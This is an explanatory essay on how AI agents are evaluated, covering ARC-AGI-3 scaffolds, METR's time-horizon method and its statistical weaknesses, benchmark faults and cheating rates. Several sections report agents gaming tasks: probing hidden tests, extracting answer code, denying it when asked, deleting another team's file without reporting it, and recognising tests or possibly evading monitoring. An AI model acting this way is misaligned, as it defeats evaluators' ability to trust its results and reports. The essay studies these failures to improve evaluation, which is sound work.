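| Gemini video | Not given | In a separate blog post | Not given | Supplied examples, in the blog post | Not at first |
| Devin's Upwork job | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Waiting list only |
| Cursor's browser | Not given | None during the run; earlier work partly described | Tokens only | Specifications and libraries visible in the code | Code at once, instructions days later |
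| C compiler | Earlier models' failures, but no count for Opus 4.6 | Described in detail | Just under $20,000 | No internet; training data not discussed | Code at once |

None of the four gave a full count of attempts. A company could reasonably say that a project of this size is too expensive to repeat 50 times, but it could still report, at no extra cost, how many earlier versions it abandoned.

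### Moving goalposts and easy targets

People impressed by such demonstrations complain that sceptics raise the standard each time an agent meets it. Cursor's browser is their best example. On 16 January the standard was that it compile and show a simple page. On 19 January the browser showed Google's home page, with flaws. A month later Software Improvement Group asked whether agents could build a browser engine and answered "not yet", largely because the code would be hard to maintain. It did accept that Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment.

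The complaint is only partly fair, because different people set the two standards. The programmer who set the first had doubted Cursor's evidence rather than the ability of agents, and later built a browser with an agent. The argument over borrowed libraries was also legitimate, since Truell himself had introduced the words "from-scratch".

Enthusiasts can also lower a standard. Early in January, Willison predicted that somebody would build a "full web browser" mostly with AI by 2029. Later that month, he wrote that Cursor's browser was roughly the quality he had in mind and that he might have been off by three years. But Cursor's browser lacked working JavaScript, so most people would not consider it a full browser.

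Sceptics complain that companies choose tasks that suit their agents. The compiler is the strongest example. C has a precise definition, large test suites and an existing compiler, GCC, that can supply the right answer on demand. Lin chose a browser partly because it is "well specified" and anyone can see how well it works. In his prediction, Willison had called the existing test suites for browsers "the cheat code". Very few offices could give an agent similar specifications, tests or correct answers for their own work.

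These projects would take skilled people months or years, but they are unusually easy to check, and people had solved them before. This is a more serious problem than moving goalposts because it limits what anyone can infer about other work, even from a completely honest demonstration.

Carlini gave each model in the Claude 4 series the same project, building a compiler, so nobody could change the standard after seeing the result. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The earlier failures make the success much more informative than it would have been alone.

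## Why runs of many steps are hard to score

Carlini's comparison of several models on one project was a small benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to every agent and score by the same rule. Benchmarks count failures as well as successes, so they avoid the main weakness of demonstrations. But their scores can still be badly wrong. Over hundreds of steps, an agent may fail because its scaffold deleted its notes, or pass because it found the answer key. A grader that checks only the end result won't detect either problem.

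### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by acting. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the median for people who completed the same level.

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% (ARC Prize, *Results*), but only with a "provider adapter", as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard scaffold it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

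The adapter changes what the model remembers. OpenAI had looked into this in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the standard scaffold. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early moves.

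OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize has since found a similar effect in its own tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

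| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard scaffold | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

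With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. On the standard scaffold, the best score is more than three times the worst, probably because the model keeps losing its reasoning and has to redo much of it. The adapter also costs less at every setting. A tester who tried only the standard scaffold at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 98%.

ARC Prize says the standard scaffold shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal interface, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The 100% is therefore the more useful figure for judging what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in Codex, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in its products. The 70.3% is better for comparing models from different companies without their own memory tools. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard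 set-up in July as fair. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

It is easy to compare scores from the two set-ups by mistake. ARC Prize's list of results puts GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the standard scaffold, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, from the adapter. On the standard scaffold alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is a very large gain for two months, but it leaves more than a third of the possible score unearned. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for using the 99.9% to declare the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize says that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because its games have fixed rules and clear goals, while the real world is much messier.

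ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third scaffold that let the model write and run code. For one maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' movements. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

### When cheating decides the score

An agent cheats when it gets a task marked as solved in a way the task's designers did not intend. In June 2026, cheating made one of METR's measurements nearly useless. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

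METR had to decide what to do with those runs, and calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50% if they drop those runs (three out of six), and 70% if they count cheating as success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which predicted success falls to one half, so it is shorter than these tasks under the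 first treatment, equal to their length under the second, and longer under the third.

When the horizon is longer than the longest tasks, very little data constrains the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. A figure of 270 hours therefore extrapolates far beyond anything the model attempted. Leaving out the runs created a different problem, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so it barely limits the estimate.

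Even without cheating, estimates at the long end of this scale are sensitive to which tasks are included. METR at the time put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, but METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about eight or 20 hours (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and each rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the agent could not have done the task honestly, though it may have just found a shortcut first. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equal to doing the work. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes the agent cheats at random, but it may well cheat more on tasks it finds hard. All three numbers also depend on METR having caught the cheating, because a run that fooled the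 reviewers counts as an honest success in every row of the table.

METR's independent measurement failed, so it judged GPT-5.6 Sol from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. Relying partly on the company's numbers was a reasonable fallback, but it gave the public less independent evidence than people would expect from an outside evaluation.

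GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. In May 2026 METR found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate (cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*). In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Evaluators therefore can't rely on an agent's own account and have to read the transcripts, which can be extremely long. The American standards agency NIST (2025) recommends using software to analyse transcripts and sharing any examples of cheating it finds, so that others can improve their benchmarks.

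### How much cheating rates differ

Models cheat at different rates, so cheating can change their ranking as well as inflate their scores. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Some of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

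| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A benchmark that does not check for cheating could overstate the scores of the models at the bottom of this table much more than those at the top. But nobody can use these rates to correct another benchmark's scores, because Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and defines cheating more broadly than fooling a grader. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. METR also thinks the wording of a task and the scaffold's prompts affect how often a model cheats.

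OpenAI's models had the highest rate of detected cheating in METR's June results and the lowest rate in Gray Swan's December results. The company may have fixed much of the problem, but results from two different tests cannot establish that. Writing about GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Mowshowitz still warned users about this kind of cheating, also called reward hacking, and thought the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. His impression is less systematic than Gray Swan's test, but it covers a wider range of uses.

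In its June report, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. On that reasoning, a rate of 0.8% is reassuring only if Gray Swan could catch a model that was trying to hide its actions.

### Faulty tasks and graders

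An agent can also pass without cheating or doing any work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. In some of these tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged booking. The grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that changes nothing passes these tasks.

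This error is unusually easy to test for. Anyone who builds a benchmark can run an agent that does nothing and see what it scores. If that agent scores 38%, a real agent's 50% shows much less ability than it seems to.

Evaluators have fixed some of these problems. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues excluded the faulty airline tasks from their reliability study, which left them with a smaller sample. Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for benchmark builders and applied it to CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, where it reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. The maintainers of CORE-Bench found that their grader had been rejecting correct answers, which made agents' scores too low.

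Instructions can be faulty too. Metavert describes tasks in METR's set in which agents were told to reach a certain score, then penalised for aiming for exactly that score. Failing such a task shows that the agent and the task's author understood the instructions differently, and may not be evidence about the agent's ability at all.

Errors like these matter more as agents improve. Lee gives the example of MMLU, an older test of general knowledge in which about 6.5% of the questions contain mistakes. The mistakes have little effect on the score of a model that gets 40%. But they prevent any model from legitimately scoring much above 93%, so the differences between the best models, which score from 88% to 93%, may be mostly noise. The errors in SWE-bench Verified imply a similar problem near the top of that benchmark.

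### Passing the tests and getting the work accepted

A benchmark with no faulty tasks would still measure only what its tests check. In the login example, an agent could pass the empty-password test by adding a check to the web page without fixing the same bug in the mobile app. It could also copy the same few lines into six places, so the next programmer to change the password rules would have to find all six.

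A project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, would probably reject both fixes. They have to maintain a change for years, so they care whether it fits the rest of the code, whether others can understand it and whether it fixes the cause of the bug. Cursor's browser, which worked but was very hard to maintain, is an extreme case.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. If a test expects an error message with particular wording, a good solution with a different message fails. The usual remedy for both problems is to have experts judge the whole piece of work. But experts are slow and expensive, and they may disagree, so most benchmarks still rely on automatic tests.

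### Answers an agent has already seen

Contamination occurs when an agent has access to a task's answer. The answer may have been in the model's training data, which is hard to rule out for any task that has been on the public web, or the agent may find it during the run. NIST calls the second kind solution contamination and defines it by comparison with real use. Searching for documentation is what a programmer would do, but looking up the future fix for the bug it is working on gives an agent information that no programmer could have had. NIST's example is SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's precautions before each run are meant to prevent this kind of contamination.

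NIST's counts of successful cheating are best read as minimums. People checked every case it reports, so false alarms should be rare, but NIST warns that its software may have missed some cases.

Keeping tasks secret is the most common defence against contamination through training data. Gray Swan and ARC Prize both do this. ARC Prize publishes some games and tests leading models on others, which it calls "semi-private" because it has to send them through the model developers' own systems. The developers agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

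ARC Prize also compares scores on the two sets. The public games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder, so an agent should do better on the semi-private ones. But with the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard. ARC Prize accepts differences of up to 15 percentage points when it verifies outside submissions, so this gap is far too small to show that the model had benefited from public material about the games, though it might be a faint sign of it.

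### Tests that a model recognises

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the tasks are secret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and described the model's awareness of its situation as substantial. A model that recognises a test may follow rules more carefully than usual, and in principle it could also do worse on purpose. Either way, its score may not show a company how the model will behave once deployed.

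The model's written reasoning can reveal some of this, and OpenAI let METR read it unedited. The public normally gets no such access, so an outsider who repeated the test would probably notice less. METR also says that a test before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading a company's monitoring. Establishing that takes deep access to the company's internal systems. This need for access is one of the better arguments that public tests will never settle how capable and trustworthy agents are.

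### What a careful evaluation costs

Many of these errors would shrink if evaluators ran more tests and read more transcripts, but that takes time and money. METR runs each task six times, which adds up to about 1,000 runs for each model. In theory these take about a day, but the software that runs them breaks or tasks turn out to need fixing, and METR has to start some runs again. Language models and keyword searches then flag possible cheating, staff look for more by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles on a score. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, even when the tasks and human baselines already exist.

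Harder tasks would make the time horizon less fragile, but they need new human baselines. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of ten such tasks would cost at least $240,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month.

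Running the agents is expensive too. The 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's table cost about $360,000, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. ARC Prize does only one run per setting, which is understandable at these prices, so the results don't show how much of the difference between two settings is due to chance. Chance might explain why GPT-6 Astra did better on the standard scaffold with no reasoning than with a little.

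### What an evaluation report should state

Suppose a company announces that its agent solved 80% of the tasks in a benchmark. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know the exact model version, the effort setting, the token limit and the cost. The reader also needs a description of the scaffold, including what it keeps when a conversation grows too long. If the company used its own scaffold, a second score from a standard one would show how much the company's scaffold contributed.

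The report should then state how many runs the evaluators did per task, whether they averaged them or took the best, and the margin of error. It should define what counted as cheating and describe how the evaluators looked for it and how often they found it. If the result depends on how they counted those runs, they should publish it under each way of counting them. A good report also gives the score of an agent that does nothing, lists the tasks the evaluators removed as faulty, and states whether the tasks or their answers were ever public. It should also disclose any signs that the model recognised the test.

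METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol meets much of this standard. Its best feature is that it gives three estimates side by side, because a single figure of 11.3 hours would have looked like an ordinary result. But METR wrote that the cheating rate was a record and did not give the rate. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, its costs and a replay of every ARC-AGI-3 game, so anyone can watch what the model did, though its main omission is repeated runs.

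METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report's text. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result and that it understood the review to cover only confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

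## How the length of tasks agents can complete is measured

When agents become too good for a benchmark to measure their progress, it has to be replaced with a harder one, and the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by converting test results into hours of human work, so GPT-2, a model from 2019, can be placed on the same chart as the agents of 2026. But the hours are statistical estimates that depend on how long METR thinks people need for each task and on the shape of the curve it fits to the results.

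METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives two reasons for using length to measure a task's difficulty. Agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step, and the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

### From human times to a curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest are as simple as looking up a fact, and the longest would take a person more than a day of work. People and agents generally get the same instructions, and a program scores their answers.

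METR first times people doing the tasks. Typically about four people attempt each one, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that suits quantities differing by multiples. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

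METR then runs each agent six times on every task and records each run as a success or a failure. To these results it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task and p is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. A computer finds the values of h and β that best match the recorded runs.

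Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, which is the number of times that 12 hours has to be halved. The 80% horizon is therefore

12 / 2²·³¹ ≈ 2.4 hours.

The same curve gives the agent's chance of success at any other length.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
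| 1.5 hours | 86% |
| 3 hours | 77% |
| 6 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% |
| 48 hours | 23% |

The agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. It would complete about six in seven tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and a third of those that take three working days. A slope of 0.6 is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.57.

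METR fits one smooth curve to a model's results on all tasks, so the curve can be far from the model's actual success rate at some task lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model failing every task between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. The post also objects that METR had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for comparing the leading models of 2025. With so few tasks, a company could improve its position on the chart by getting slightly better at a few of them.

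The example agent should also succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What the hours refer to

A 12-hour horizon means that an agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, not that it can work on its own for 12 hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. An agent can also run for days and fail, so its running time alone is a poor measure of how hard a task it can do.

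METR doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. It would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up and work in parallel. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. To find that fault, the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

### Doubling times from March 2025 to November 2026

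METR's first study, in March 2025, used 170 tasks. It found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than threefold growth per year. METR calculates the doubling time by plotting horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and drawing a straight line through them. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves, so the method does not force the growth to look exponential.

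METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that in January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. It made many of the updates because the old version was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than before, and the other 26 times are estimates. This is a serious weakness, because the long tasks matter most for measuring the best agents.

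METR also re-estimated 14 models. Here are four of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Horizon with 170 tasks | Horizon with 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | +11% |

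Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The choice of starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the new tasks do. A doubling time of 131 days means about sevenfold growth in a year, while 89 days means about seventeenfold. The same chart can support either rate, so forecasters who use it should state which years they included.

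Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to come close to the limits of the new task set. METR's first estimate for the model was 14.5 hours. METR then corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the curve-fitting that pulls estimates towards moderate values, and in March Cotra gave the figure as 12 hours.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by randomly resampling its tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time. When an agent succeeds at most of the long tasks, only a few failures determine where the curve falls, and a sample that leaves them out can give an extremely long horizon. That's why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours, a little less than half the estimate, to 66 hours, more than five times the estimate.

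When METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Two of its three June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far above that limit. METR's tasks could no longer show whether the models were still improving at a steady rate.

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's time horizon update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as some open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which agents did worse. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks agents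 can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

That rate means roughly tenfold growth in a year. It is much faster than the original seven-month doubling time, but slower than the 89-day doubling time METR had already found for models released since 2024. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the January revision alone had changed the doubling time by a fifth, so comparing them can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026. Newsroom America wrongly gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which is close to METR's January figure for models since 2023. The original figure, from March 2025, was seven months.

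At 3.6 months per doubling, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would become a 40-hour working week in a little over six months, so the new result roughly fits the old one. It also suggests that Cotra was right to withdraw her January forecast as too low.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Another test, MirrorCode, had already gone far beyond 16 hours. Epoch AI and METR launched it in June 2026. An agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It can run the original but cannot see its source code or use the internet. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees, so a table of the right answers to the visible tests would fail.

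Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. The developers believe an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At the $50 an hour that METR pays its human testers, two weeks of work would cost $4,000. The best rebuilt versions failed only one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for dates, so strictly speaking no agent has solved the task.

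Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that agents rebuilt 17 of 25 programs perfectly at least once and scored above 99% on four more. They struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, followed by a mathematics package and an email authentication library. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

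The count of 17 is based on the best run by any model, so it shows what agents can do at best rather than what a user should expect. The best single model, Opus 4.7, scored 56% (The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*).

Agents may also have seen the original code in training, because most of these programs are open source. The developers screened for memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs for which there was no sign of it and failed on some for which there was. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain most of the successes, but the developers can't rule out that it helped.

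These results can't be converted into a time horizon because nobody timed people on the tasks. The estimate for gotree ranges widely, from about 80 to 680 working hours, but even the low end is five times METR's 16-hour limit, and the model that did the work was on sale to the public. For programming, the limit was evidently due to METR's tasks rather than the agents' abilities.

Agents tested on MirrorCode also had far larger budgets than usual. Epoch AI says many programming benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. One of the largest MirrorCode runs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. An agent limited to $10 may score low on the same task because of its budget.

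MirrorCode is still a favourable test for agents because, as with Carlini's compiler, they can get the right answer from an existing program whenever they need one. A programmer building something new has to find out what it should do, which may be most of the work.

### How wrong the human times could be

METR treats the time each task takes a human as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in those times. The confidence intervals became 14% wider, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

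The horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's times were all off by the typical difference in speed between people, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about five hours or about 28. METR (2026) had warned in January that its error bars were historically about a factor of two each way, and wider for the newest models. It saw little point in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

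Witkin argued that METR's human times are too long, but the reanalysis found that one error makes them too short, because METR's averages leave out people who worked on a task for hours and failed. Counting those people lengthens the human times and raises agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. That is small compared with the gap of 5 to 18 times that Witkin cited between METR's own maintainers and its hired testers, but the two corrections measure different things. METR's times may be about right or even too short for a manager deciding whether to give a job to an agent or a new freelancer, though they are probably much too long for a manager who has an expert on the project.

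A uniform error in the human times would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Witkin thinks the error is larger for long tasks. If the error grew gradually with task length, the trend would change little. Suppose the true time for a task is proportional to METR's time raised to the power 0.9. METR would then exaggerate the length of a 16-hour task about twice as much as that of a one-minute task, but correcting the doubling time would only mean dividing it by 0.9, which turns 3.6 months into four. An error confined to the longest tasks would matter more, because it would affect only the newest models' results. METR also relies most on estimates for those tasks.

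METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make its times for those tasks too short compared with the rest. Horizons would then be growing faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Even with perfect human times, METR's formula would have a problem, because it assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI models solved it, much as examiners estimate a question's difficulty from which students get it right. They then estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

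The difficulty of METR's tasks for AI models rises fairly steadily with task length over most of the range, but it hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder than a three-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. At the original seven-month doubling time, a tenfold increase takes almost two years.

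To check their result, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the groups of related tasks, fitted their curves to the rest and predicted the agents' success on the tasks left out. Their two statistical models predicted that success better than a METR-style formula on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of two to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, all the methods gave nearly the same curves.

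The criticism therefore applies mainly to the early part of the chart. It may help explain why GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half in the January revision. When results do not follow the formula METR fits to them, the estimated horizon depends on which tasks are in the set. The lower figures for GPT-4 also contributed to the faster trend since 2023, so a forecast that starts from that year relies partly on models in the range where the time humans take is least informative.

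Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs provide less evidence than METR's formula implies. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs on one task therefore provide much less evidence than one run on each of six tasks, and METR could narrow its intervals more by adding tasks than by adding runs.

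But the same study also supports the chart. Besides horizons, Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model a general ability score that has no connection to hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). METR's line seems to be a good record of how agents' ability on these tasks has grown, even where its hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they would rather not call the quantity a time horizon if difficulty does not follow human time.

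### Whether human time is the right scale

The time a task takes people is a useful scale only if it predicts how difficult the task is for agents. It predicts difficulty well for METR's software tasks, but less well for some other kinds of work. METR reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

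One reason could be that agents fail at things people hardly notice doing. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures that OSWorld's creators examined in their test of everyday computer use (METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025)). A person clicks the right button without thinking, so the time a person needs is a poor measure of that kind of difficulty. For questions about videos, length predicted difficulty so weakly that METR could not calculate a horizon.

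Growth rates also differed in that study. The doubling time was about three months for competition mathematics and 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. METR found no area where growth was slower than exponential. The figures date from mid-2025, but they are a reason not to apply the doubling time for software to another occupation without measuring it there.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, the way one degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Without equal steps, Lewis argues, people cannot tell whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". The flat stretch is an example, since a tenfold increase there represents much less progress than a tenfold increase elsewhere. Lewis is probably right about ability in general, but METR can defend a narrower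 claim, that agents have an even chance of completing much longer software tasks than they did a year ago. Even if nobody can say how much "better" the agents have become, that claim is useful to anyone deciding what to delegate.

METR's logistic curve is a convenient summary, but it does not explain why agents fail at longer tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it with a different formula, exponential decay, on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two formulas ranked models in much the same way and gave horizons of similar size, so the logistic curve's fit is weak evidence about what happens during a long run.

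The alternatives also have drawbacks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used in its assessment of Anthropic, can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie scores to human time. But its points mean little to most people, whereas everyone understands a working week.

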